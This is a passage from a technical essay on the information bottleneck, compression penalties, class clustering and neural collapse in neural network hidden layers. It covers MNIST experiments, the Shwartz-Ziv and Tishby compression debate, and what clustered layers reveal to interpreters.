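| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.633 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.689 | 4.5 |

If the two images belong to the same class, all of this is within-class information, which only lowers the score. The objective therefore improves as the images move together and is best when they coincide.

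If the images belong to different classes, the same information counts toward both I(X;T) and I(Y;T). The score is then (1 − β) times the value in the table, which rises with distance as long as β is below 1, but hardly at all beyond about six noise widths. Two clusters 10 units apart score practically the same as two clusters 100 units apart, so a cluster's nearest neighbor isn't necessarily the class it most resembles.

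The pull between images of the same class also fades with distance. Moving two images from 2 units apart to 1 saves 0.23 nats, while moving them from 6 units to 5 saves only 0.01. A class that starts out as two distant clumps may therefore stay that way.

### A penalty computed from pairs of images

Computing I(X;T) exactly for thousands of images is impractical. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, replace it with an estimate based on the distances between pairs of images. With noise of standard deviation 1, and without an extra smoothing width that the full method includes, the estimate is

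−(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2) ]

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j in the layer before the noise. If all the images coincide, the estimate is zero. If they form tight clusters that are far apart, the expression in brackets is the share of images in the same cluster as image i. The estimate is then the entropy of the cluster number, so once a network has formed clusters, the IB penalty equals the DIB penalty.

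Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017) prove in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* that this kind of estimate is exact for well-separated clusters and is otherwise an upper bound. It can be well above the true value for partly separated images. For example, two images a small distance d apart get an estimate of about d²/4 nats, twice the true amount.

The prediction term in the objective is also approximate. The decoder, the second half of the network, predicts the label from the noisy layer, and its average error gives a lower bound on I(Y;T). Training therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true objective.

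### Ten digits in a two-unit layer

Kolchinsky and colleagues applied this method to the MNIST digits. Each 784-pixel image passed through two layers of 800 units and then a two-unit bottleneck, to which they added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The decoder had one more layer of 800 units and an output for each of the ten digits. Because the bottleneck had two units, they could plot every image as a point in a plane.

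They trained the network for 200 passes through the training images, in batches of 128. For each β, they made 20 runs and kept the one with the best objective value. The results below are for the training images.

With the ordinary IB objective they found only three kinds of solution:

- At β = 0, the layer determined the digit almost perfectly but also held much more, about 8 nats in all, compared with 2.30 nats for the digit alone.
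- As soon as β was above 0, each digit formed its own compact cluster, and I(X;T) fell to about 2.30 nats.
- From about β = 0.45, all the images collapsed into a single cluster.

This agrees with the theory except for the last switch, which should occur at β = 1.

With the squared penalty on I(X;T), the number of clusters did change with β. Kolchinsky and colleagues show solutions with ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. In the three-cluster solution, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster, and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently, and the researchers saw no meaningful pattern in the groupings.

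The digits 1 and 7 are the two most frequent in MNIST's training set, with 6,742 and 6,265 images. If all digits were equally common, the 45 ways of leaving two digits on their own would score equally, but with the actual frequencies, leaving 1 and 7 on their own scores highest. Since the researchers kept the best of 20 runs, frequency may explain why these two digits stood alone.

### The networks merged more than they should have

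Kolchinsky and colleagues describe their solutions as very close to optimal, meaning close to the frontier. That is true of any compact clusters made of whole classes, because I(Y;T) then equals I(X;T). But the squared objective also favors a particular point on the frontier, the one where I(X;T) is 1/(2β). They don't report how close their clusters came to that point, but it is easy to work out from the cluster sizes. The table assumes that all digits are equally common, and information is in nats:

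| β | Ideal I(X;T) | Clusters found | Their I(X;T) | Best grouping of whole digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 10 clusters |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.50 to 1.75 | 10 clusters |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.639 | 3 clusters, with 5, 3 and 2 digits |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 2 clusters, with 9 digits and 1 |

(The meaning of β in the squared objective depends on the unit. A β of 0.5 in nats corresponds to about 0.35 in bits.)

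At β = 0.5, the solution that puts eight digits in one cluster has 0.639 nats of information, well short of the ideal 1 nat. It scores 0.435, while clusters of 5, 3 and 2 digits would score 0.4996, against a maximum of 0.5. Of the eight ways to divide ten digits among three clusters by size, 8, 1 and 1 gives the lowest score. Even two clusters of five digits would score higher, at 0.453. Using the actual digit frequencies raises the solution's information only to 0.67 nats.

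At β = 0.2 the optimal solution keeps all ten digits apart, but the network formed six clusters. At β = 2 it formed only one cluster, although separating a single digit from the rest would have scored 0.114 instead of 0. So whenever the number or sizes of the clusters were not optimal, the network had compressed too much. The early collapse under the ordinary objective was also excessive compression.

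The noise alone can't explain this, because the same network fit ten well-separated clusters into two units at β = 0.05. Imperfect optimization is a more likely cause, since a run can get stuck, but it doesn't by itself explain why the errors are all in the same direction.

The estimate of I(X;T) might explain the switch at 0.45. Suppose all the images lie at one point and training begins to move the digits slightly apart. If the variance of their positions is V, the layer gains about V/2 nats of information about the digit, and the true I(X;T) also rises by V/2, but the estimate rises by V. With the ordinary objective, a small separation therefore raises the score only if β is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the single cluster is a local optimum, even though ten fully separated clusters would score higher for any β below 1. A decoder that is slow to pick up small separations would lower the 1/2 limit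 further, which fits the observed switch.

The same calculation can be made for the squared objective. There, a merged cluster starts to split only while I(X;T) is below 1/(4β), which is half the ideal. This fits all four solutions:

- At β = 0.05 the limit is 5 nats, more than the digits contain, so nothing stops them from separating.
- At β = 0.2 it is 1.25 nats, and any six clusters of whole digits already have at least 1.50.
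- At β = 0.5 it is 0.5 nats, and the three clusters already have 0.639.
- At β = 2 it is 0.125 nats. The digits should move slightly apart, but by less than the width of the noise, so they would still look like a single cluster.

This is only a conjecture. It describes small movements away from merged clusters, whereas training starts from random weights. Kolchinsky and colleagues also attribute the early switch to practical details in general, without separating them. The conjecture could be tested by training with Kolchinsky and Tracey's lower bound on the entropy, which underestimates how much small separations raise it. If the estimate causes the early switch, the collapse should then come later.

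### What the network could not show

The hard clusters were partly a result of the experiment's design. A mixture that reports the digit some of the time and a fixed symbol otherwise also lies on the IB's frontier. At β = 0.5, reporting the digit 43% of the time would give the ideal 1 nat. But the network sends each image to one point and adds noise around it, so it can't send the same image sometimes to the digit's own cluster and sometimes to a shared one. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that networks would learn hard clusters rather than such mixtures if they could represent both.

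A layer of two units is also unusually small. This makes the clusters easy to see, but one digit's cluster may have to pass through others to reach a better position. That is easier to avoid in a layer with hundreds of units.

Kolchinsky and colleagues report that the groupings differed between runs, but not how many different groupings there were, how often each occurred, or whether digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, shared a cluster more often than chance would predict. These omissions are the main gap in the evidence on whether networks find sensible groupings. The differences between runs show that the objective and the data don't fix a single grouping, but networks could still have a moderate tendency toward sensible ones.

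### Other penalties, and plateaus in the results

Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the same layer sizes and a wider range of penalties. They raised I(X;T) to the power 1.5, 2 or 3, or used an exponential function of it. They counted the clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and doesn't require the number of groups in advance.

In theory, I(Y;T) should fall smoothly as β increases. In the experiments it stayed level over a range of β and then dropped suddenly. Each level corresponded to a number of clusters, with the highest level at ten clusters and lower ones as clusters merged. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues consider the cause of the drops unknown and do not prove the link to the number of clusters.

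We should expect jumps from a network that forms hard clusters of whole classes. The curve is smooth only if every point on the IB's frontier is available, and most of those points require mixtures. Groupings of ten equally common classes have only a few dozen different entropies, so a network restricted to these groupings has to jump from one entropy to another. In effect, networks trained on the IB objective found the DIB's solutions.

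Their practical advice also suggests that networks tend to merge too much. They recommend starting with the β that theory gives for the desired amount of information and, if the network ends up on too low a level, reducing β until it reaches the next level up.

The shape of the penalty also mattered. Gently curved penalties worked poorly, probably because they were too close to the ordinary linear one. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues tested their steep exponential penalty, which aims for a chosen level of compression, here 2 bits. In theory, I(X;T) should then be 1.97 bits at β = 1 and 1.96 bits at β = 8, and their networks stayed close to 2 bits over a wide range of β. Clustering whole digits can come very close to this target, since two clusters of three digits and two clusters of two give 1.97 bits.

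They also trained a different kind of network, with a bottleneck of 128 units, on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset with 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes. An exponential penalty again produced solutions at different levels of compression. This makes it less likely that the method works only with two units, but they counted clusters only for MNIST, so the experiment shows little about how the larger layer grouped the classes.

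### Compressing within classes without merging them

In all of these experiments, one penalty did two jobs. It removed differences between images of the same class, and once it was strong enough it merged classes. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by minimizing

prediction loss + β₁ × (total penalty) + β₂ × (within-class penalty)

The total penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T). In their classification experiments, the second penalty is the average divergence between the noisy activity for an image and a target distribution for the image's class. This penalty is an upper bound on the within-class information I(X;T|Y). Zhang and colleagues prove that it equals I(X;T|Y) plus a term for how far the class as a whole is from its target.

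Each target is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. If the layer's noise also has variance 1, the penalty for an image is half its squared distance from the center of its class's target. Two images a distance d apart, on opposite sides of the center and equally far from it, have an average penalty of d²/8 nats, which matches the true information when the signal is weak relative to the noise. Unlike the true information, the penalty keeps growing with distance, so it also pulls distant images toward the center.

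The within-class penalty can be zero while every class keeps its own cluster, so increasing β₂ does not push the network to merge classes, and any pressure to merge them comes from β₁.

Zhang and colleagues place the centers at the corners of a regular simplex, a generalization of the equilateral triangle in which all corners are equally far apart. Training can change the size of this shape, but not its proportions. By design, the distances between centers do not reflect similarity between classes, so the centers for collies and retrievers would be as far apart as those for collies and teapots.

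They tested the method mainly on small training sets, where a network can easily memorize irrelevant details. BloodMNIST contains microscope images of eight types of blood cell, and CIFAR-100 contains small color photographs in 100 classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes, in percent:

| Training set | No penalty | Within-class penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST, all 11,959 images | 92.90 | 94.36 | 94.52 |
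| BloodMNIST, 20 images per class | 63.49 | 71.84 | 72.22 |
| BloodMNIST, 4 images per class | 45.31 | 46.50 | 48.72 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per class | 56.01 | 57.79 | 58.04 |

Compression clearly helped, especially with 20 blood cell images per class. The evidence for using two separate penalties is weaker. On the blood cell images, adding the total penalty to the within-class penalty raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the standard deviation between runs was about 1.8. On CIFAR-100, the total penalty alone reached 57.95% accuracy, almost as much as both together. The clearest support for using both comes from outlining glands in tissue images after training on eight examples. The within-class penalty alone reduced the overlap with the correct outlines from 0.60 to 0.54, while both together gave 0.61.

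Spacing the centers equally made little difference. With 20 blood cell images per class, accuracy was 72.1% with equally spaced centers and 71.4% with centers that started at random positions and could move freely. This gap was again smaller than the variation between runs.

Plots of the blood cell network's hidden layer show tighter and better separated classes with both penalties than with neither. Zhang and colleagues expect less benefit when the classes are already easy to separate, or when differences within a class matter for the task, because the second penalty removes those differences.

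## Class clusters in networks trained without a compression term

Most classifiers are trained only to predict labels. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on I(Y;T), but the loss does not penalize I(X;T) or H(T), so Kolchinsky and colleagues treat ordinary training as the case β = 0, where any hidden layer that determines the class is optimal. When they trained their digit network this way, each digit still had its own cluster in the two-unit layer, but each cluster was spread out. The need to predict explains why the digits separated, but not why images of the same digit often draw together in ordinary networks.

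### The claim that training compresses by itself

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed that ordinary training compresses without a penalty. Their network had seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, and learned a yes-or-no rule on 4,096 possible inputs. Its units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and used the combination of bins as T.

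Training had two phases in 50 networks with different starting weights. For a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Then I(X;T), the information the layers held about the input, fell slowly for thousands of epochs.

They attributed the fall to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. Once the training error is small, the adjustments are mostly noise, and they argued that this random drift removes information not needed to predict the labels. The final layers lay close to the IB's frontier. They believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", although in their runs with only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

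In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested each part of this account. They reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers did not compress in either the small network or a larger one trained on MNIST. When they computed each weight adjustment from the whole training set, which removes the randomness of SGD, the tanh networks still compressed.

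The link between compression and overfitting also did not hold. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted while it compressed, and some networks that did not compress generalized well. Shwartz-Ziv still restated the claims about the two phases and the convergence to the IB's frontier in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021).

### Why the binned estimate moves when the information cannot

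The true I(X;T) was the same throughout training in the tanh networks. Tanh is strictly increasing, so it never maps two different values to the same output. With almost any weights, each of the 4,096 inputs therefore has its own pattern of activity in every layer, even the one with two units, because a pair of real numbers can take far more than 4,096 values. If the inputs are equally likely, I(X;T) is 12 bits. For continuous inputs it is infinite. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that similar problems arise with ReLU, although a single ReLU unit discards the differences between negative inputs.

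Binning makes the quantity finite, but it then measures something else. The network has no noise, so the input determines the bin, and

I(X;Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T))

This is the DIB's compression term, computed for clusters whose boundaries the researcher chose. Finer bins give higher values, up to the full 12 bits.

Saxe and colleagues show the effect with a single tanh unit that receives a normally distributed input multiplied by a weight. With 30 bins, the entropy of the bin number is as follows:

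| Weight | H(Bin(T)), in bits | True I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | infinite |
| 1 | 4.9 | infinite |
| 10 | 2.0 | infinite |
| 100 | 1.2 | infinite |

Small weights keep the activity in the few bins around zero. A weight of 1 spreads it almost evenly over all 30 bins, and large weights push nearly every input into one of the two end bins. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. With ReLU, half of the inputs land in the bin at zero while the rest spread over more bins as the weights grow, so the estimate only rises.

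A network can also compress part of its input without reducing its total information about the input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, and added noise when measuring information to keep it finite. Information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, but information about the whole input did not fall. The drop occurred while the network was still fitting the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

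### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made I(X;T) meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly affected their classifier, which misclassified 51 validation images, compared with about 50 without noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it misclassified 2,200.

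Their simplest example has one tanh unit with a noise level of 0.01 and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. Training increases the weight w and keeps the bias near −2.3w, so that the steep part of the curve falls between the classes. If the four inputs are equally likely, the unit's activity before noise and its information about the input are roughly:

| w | Activity for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | I(X;T), in bits |
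|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 0.81 |

At first the unit's outputs for the four inputs move apart, and the information rises to 2 bits. Then the outputs for the three inputs of the same class reach the flat end of the activation function one after another and become indistinguishable under the noise. The information ends at 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the label, so the unit has become a noisy copy of the class label. This compression results from large weights and an activation function that flattens out, not from any term in the loss.

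Adding noise to the network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave the same result. In the fifth hidden layer, I(X;T) rose until about epoch 28, while the inputs spread out along a curve, and fell from about epoch 80, when inputs of the same class began to cluster. The entropy of the binned activity followed the same course. That entropy can also fall in a noiseless network, so the earlier studies had been tracking clustering.

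Neither measure of clustering is fully reliable. With a lot of noise, the inputs of a class are indistinguishable from the start, so I(X;T) does not fall as they move closer together. Binning fails in wide layers. In the noiseless MNIST network, even two bins per unit put almost every image in its own combination of bins, so the entropy stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training. Distances between pairs of images did reveal the clusters. After one epoch, images of the same digit were already closer together than images of different digits in the last two layers, while the first two showed little change.

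Goldfeld and colleagues tested whether clustering mattered by retraining the small network with a constraint that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops the weights from growing. The tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the loss on test data began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. With the constraint, it never rose. They conclude that compression and generalization may not be causally related. The comparison shows that this network could generalize without compressing, but it is weaker evidence that compression does no good, because the constraint changes much else about the weights.

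### A classifier that fits its labels cannot merge classes

If compression does occur in an ordinary network, how far can it go? Kolchinsky and colleagues answer with a short argument about layers. In a network with k hidden layers, each computed from the one before, the variables form a chain:

Y – X – T₁ – T₂ – … – Tₖ – predicted class

Let P be the share of inputs that the network misclassifies. Fano's inequality, which earlier limited the effect of label noise, now limits what the last layer can lack:

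H(Y|Tₖ) ≤ h(P) + P log₂ (|Y| − 1)

If the network makes no errors, the right side is zero, so the last layer determines the class and I(Y;Tₖ) = H(Y). By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer also has all H(Y) bits about the class. Later layers can discard only information that distinguishes inputs within the same class.

This contradicts Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's suggestion that later layers give up some prediction for more compression. They found such a trade-off on a task with slightly noisy labels, but it is impossible with deterministic labels and no errors. In networks with connections that skip layers, the argument still holds for any group of units through which all the information must pass.

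Even a network that makes a few errors cannot completely merge two classes in any layer. With ten equally common classes and a 1% error rate, a layer can lack at most 0.11 bits of information about the label, while merging two classes completely would lose 0.2 bits. If two classes were indistinguishable in some layer, the network would misclassify at least half of their images, or 10% of the total. The three-cluster solution from the previous section, with eight digits in one cluster, allows at most about 30% accuracy.

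Arbitrary mergers, such as collies with teapots, require compression beyond the labels, which happens when the penalty is strong enough to reduce accuracy or when there are too few clusters. A classifier that has learned its labels therefore does not make them.

The argument applies to any data the network classifies without error, normally the training set. On those data, I(Y;T) is the same for every learner that fits the labels perfectly, however well it generalizes. For example, five methods in Nikolaou's *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), including random forests and a decision tree, all fit 4,096 noisy training labels almost perfectly. Each method's predictions held 99% of the available information about those labels. On new data, the methods' error rates exceeded the lowest possible rate by 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points.

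### Neural collapse

Whole classes must stay apart, but within-class information is free to vanish. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that it nearly does in the last hidden layer if training continues long after the network has fitted its labels. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with equally many images per class. They used cross-entropy, SGD and weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly toward zero at every step. Four things happened as training went on:

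- The activities for images of the same class shrank toward a single point, the class mean.
- The class means became equally far from their common center and equally far from one another.
- The weights that the final layer uses to recognize each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's choice of class came to match the class with the nearest mean.

Equal spacing fixes the angles between the class means. Measure each mean from the common center and scale it to length 1. The K vectors then sum to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of the sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and since this is zero,

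c = −1/(K − 1)

The cosine is −0.11 for ten classes, an angle of about 96 degrees, and −0.001 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, almost a right angle. Zhang and colleagues imposed this arrangement on their class centers, but here the network reaches it through training. If the collapse is complete, the distances between clusters do not reflect similarity.

Theoretical work mostly explains this with a simplified model that treats the last layer's activities as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any pattern. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, summarizes proofs that collapse is the unique best solution of this model under either cross-entropy or squared error, as long as there is weight decay. In the model, an image has no content apart from its label, so when the classes are equally common, swapping the names "retriever" and "teapot" leaves the problem unchanged,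 as it does entropy and mutual information. This symmetry produced many equally good groupings when classes were merged, but here it produces one arrangement in which all classes are alike.

### How completely real networks collapse

Collapse depends on the training method. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, report about 3,900 training runs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. Within the 200 epochs of a typical run, they saw collapse only with weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Networks often collapsed when trained with Adam, which adds weight decay to the gradient before adjusting the step size for each weight, but not when trained with AdamW, which applies the decay separately.

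For one network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the standard measures of collapse fell from their starting values by these amounts:

| Optimizer | Fall in within-class spread | Fall in departure from equal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Adam | 99.5% | 63.9% |
| AdamW | 97.2% | 32.4% |

In every case, the clusters became tight relative to the distances between them, but the move toward equal spacing was far from complete. Even with SGD and Adam, more than a third of the original departure from equal spacing remained. The measure is an average over all pairs of classes, so it doesn't show whether similar classes stayed closer together.

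Zhao and colleagues also point out that these measures usually level off at small positive values, which leaves no clear test of whether a network has collapsed. They propose a stricter check, which is whether the final layer's weights sum to zero across the classes. Full collapse requires this because the weights line up with the equally spaced, centered class means, which always sum to zero. For a simplified form of AdamW, they prove that the sum of the weights settles at a nonzero size, which rules out full collapse.

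Fitting the labels is not enough to produce tight class clusters. Rupa trained networks with cross-entropy and Adam for 600 epochs. The networks classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but the ratio of within-class to between-class variance never fell below 0.076. Rupa had to switch to squared error after the first 200 epochs to bring the ratio below 0.01.

The original measurements also used training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training data but reports that it failed on test data for a standard network trained on CIFAR10. A tight cluster of training images therefore does not guarantee that new images of the class will fall in it.

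Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect these distances to information. Suppose the layer's largest activity has length 1, and an analyst adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If V is the average squared distance of an input's activity from its class mean, then

I(X;T|Y) ≤ V/(2σ²) nats

For two equally likely images and σ = 1, this bound is the d²/8 from the previous section. Collapse makes V small, which makes the within-class information small too. Sakamoto and Sato also prove, for a class of networks with weight decay, that V can shrink long after the network has fitted its labels, which would explain a late compression phase. But the bound depends on the chosen noise as well as on the network, and halving σ quadruples it.

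### How a collapsed layer differs from a DIB optimum

A fully collapsed layer is a class copy, so it maximizes the DIB objective for every β between 0 and 1. But the objective doesn't depend on where the points are, so it can't explain why they are equally spaced, whereas the theory of neural collapse can.

In a nearly collapsed layer, H(T) is 15.9 bits as long as the 60,000 MNIST training images have 60,000 distinct activities, however tight the clusters are. At β = 1/2 the layer's DIB score is about −4.6, compared with 1.7 for the class copy and 0 for a layer that gives every image the same activity. The score improves only when activities coincide exactly or when someone groups them into bins or clusters. After such grouping, a network at 99% collapse and one at 90% can both count as perfect class copies.

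Raising the squared entropy penalty in the DIB merges classes, whereas in neural collapse, longer training with suitable weight decay tightens each class and makes the distances between classes more equal.

### What the measurements leave open about cause

The class copy is optimal for the IB, the DIB and prediction with weight decay in the simplified model, so finding one in a trained network doesn't show which of these objectives produced it. Experiments that change one part of training are more informative. Replacing tanh with ReLU removed the binned compression, constraining the weights removed the tight clusters, and changing how the optimizer applied weight decay prevented full collapse.

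These results suggest that class clusters can form in more than one way. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks, which had no weight decay, clusters formed because units reached the flat ends of tanh. Zhao and colleagues saw collapse only with weight decay. Each experiment can be explained without a hidden tendency to minimize H(T), though none rules it out.

The training loss doesn't determine how close a network comes to collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in momentum, a setting that carries part of each weight adjustment over into the next. The networks reached almost exactly the same loss, but one was much closer to collapse.

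Timing can also mislead about what causes collapse. In all 12 of Rupa's runs that met the strict criterion for collapse, the average length of the activity vectors fell to a characteristic value shortly before collapse (75 epochs on average). When Rupa multiplied the activities by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, the length returned to the same value. The length is thus a stable feature of the collapsed state, but Rupa does not consider it the trigger, because it changes together with the collapse.

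A more direct test would use labels for which compression and prediction favor different clusters. In the earlier example with four equally common classes, annotators swapped sibling labels 10% of the time, and the DIB's best clustering merged collies with retrievers once β exceeded 0.531. A network trained on those label probabilities without a compression penalty has to keep the two breeds apart to predict as well as possible. Merging them anyway would be evidence of implicit compression, provided the network could represent the better solution. If the breeds stayed apart, any implicit compression would probably be weaker than a DIB penalty with β = 0.531.

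## What a clustered hidden layer can tell an interpreter

Someone interpreting a trained network usually sees its clusters without knowing what produced them. If each class has its own tight cluster, the layer separates the labels, and a rule as simple as "choose the nearest cluster center" can recover them. But the interpreter can't conclude from the clustering alone that the members of a cluster resemble each other beyond their label, or that classes in the same cluster are related.

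Tight clusters can form even when their members have nothing in common except an assigned label. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which neural collapse occurred even though the images had random labels.

In their own experiment, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five pairs by a rule that ignored what the classes were: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the five merged labels alone. It formed five tight clusters, one of which held the airplanes and dogs. An interpreter would not find the reason for that cluster in the pictures, because airplanes and dogs were grouped together only by their shared label.

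### Subclasses inside collapsed clusters

Yang and colleagues then looked inside the five clusters, where the small remaining differences turned out to follow the original classes. Airplanes were closer to other airplanes than to dogs, although the network had never received a label that distinguished them. To measure how much of the original labeling survived, they took the following steps:

1. They reduced the last hidden layer to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together.
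2. Within each of the five clusters, they used k-means to find two subclusters, which gave ten new labels.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict these ten labels from the full hidden layer.
4. They tested it on new images with the original ten labels, naming the subclusters in whichever way matched best.

The classifier reached over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the subclusters had been unrelated to the original classes, it would have reached only about 50%. But the researchers set the method to find two subclusters in each cluster, which someone studying an unfamiliar network wouldn't know to do.

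The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs. It also appeared early in training, before the collapse, when the network formed ten clusters, one for each original class. These later drew together into five. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class in two, giving 20 labels. The network again began with ten clusters, and at the end the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

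The amount of within-class information in a collapsed layer depends on the noise, so it can be nearly zero at one noise level even though the subclasses are recoverable at another. Suppose two equally common subclasses sit at points 0.1 apart. If an analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the layer carries about 0.002 bits about the subclass. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it carries nearly the full bit. The DIB's ideal class copy puts both subclasses at exactly the same point, so no analyst could tell them apart, but ordinary training has no penalty that forces the points to coincide.

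Similar subclasses were harder to recover. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 groups of five related classes, and Yang and colleagues trained a network using only the group labels. In the vehicle group, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters, which share an invertebrate group, also mixed together. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better.

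So the structure inside a cluster can reflect similarities between subclasses. If three subclasses stand apart and two overlap, that is some evidence that the network represents those two similarly. But this evidence comes from inspecting plots by eye, and t-SNE can distort distances. The structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, and it was clearer at some learning rates and weight decay strengths than at others.

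Yang and colleagues also prove that subclasses can remain distinct in a simple case where the inputs come from four well-separated groups, two for each label. After a certain amount of training, a network with one hidden layer places inputs from the same group much closer together than inputs from different groups with the same label. The simplified model behind most theories of neural collapse can't produce this result because it ignores the inputs.

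How much variation remains within a class also depends on the data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the original measurements of neural collapse, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. Describing each class as a point in the ImageNet networks would therefore leave out most of the variation.

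Some networks keep this variation in an orderly form. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a network trained to match images of organisms with text about their biological classification. Differences within a species ended up at right angles to differences between species, so the layer could store both without mixing them. This network is a special case because its targets already contained the similarities between species.

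### Tighter clusters make worse features for other tasks

If tight clusters discard detail, they should be less useful for tasks that need it. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this with nine training losses. For each loss, they trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to recognize classes such as car models and types of food from eight other datasets.

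Class separation here is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between images in general. It is 0 if the classes are no tighter than the data as a whole and 1 if each class is a single point. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the lowest separation, 0.35, and squared error the highest, 0.85. The two networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 77.0% and 77.2%, but on car models the cross-entropy network's features gave 60.3% accuracy and the squared-error network's gave 15.3%. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between separation and average accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93.

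The losses differ in many ways, so a second experiment is more informative. Kornblith and colleagues took one loss and varied its temperature, a setting that scales the network's scores:

| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Car models | Cat and dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 77.0% | 58.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 91.7% |
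| 0.06 | 0.69 | 77.5% | 33.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.77 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 89.3% |

From 0.04 upward, accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, while accuracy on car models fell by almost 20 points. An interpreter who knew only these networks' ImageNet accuracy couldn't tell how much other detail their features provided.

The breeds are an exception, but they support the explanation, because 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are ImageNet classes and the network had therefore learned to keep most of them apart. Greater separation even helped when the researchers retrained the final classifier on a limited number of images from the original ImageNet classes. They describe such features as overfitted to the classes rather than to the training images.

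These results are compatible with the recovered subclasses. Airplanes and dogs differ far more than two models of car do, and the CIFAR-100 plots also suggest that fine differences disappear first.

The choice of loss affected only the layers near the output. Layers in the first two-thirds of the network were very similar whichever loss the researchers used, and when they retrained the whole network on each new dataset, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses. Tight clusters in the last layer are therefore weak evidence of what earlier layers contain, and those earlier layers are a better place to start looking for details that the label leaves out.

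### Next words and human categories

Language models seem to have a richer target than image classifiers. They learn to predict the next word (or piece of a word), and many contexts allow several. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) gives the example "Mary broke the", which is likely to be followed by the name of a rigid, medium-sized object. Another context about breaking things would allow many of the same words, so the two contexts would have overlapping targets, as pictures of collies and retrievers did when annotators confused them.

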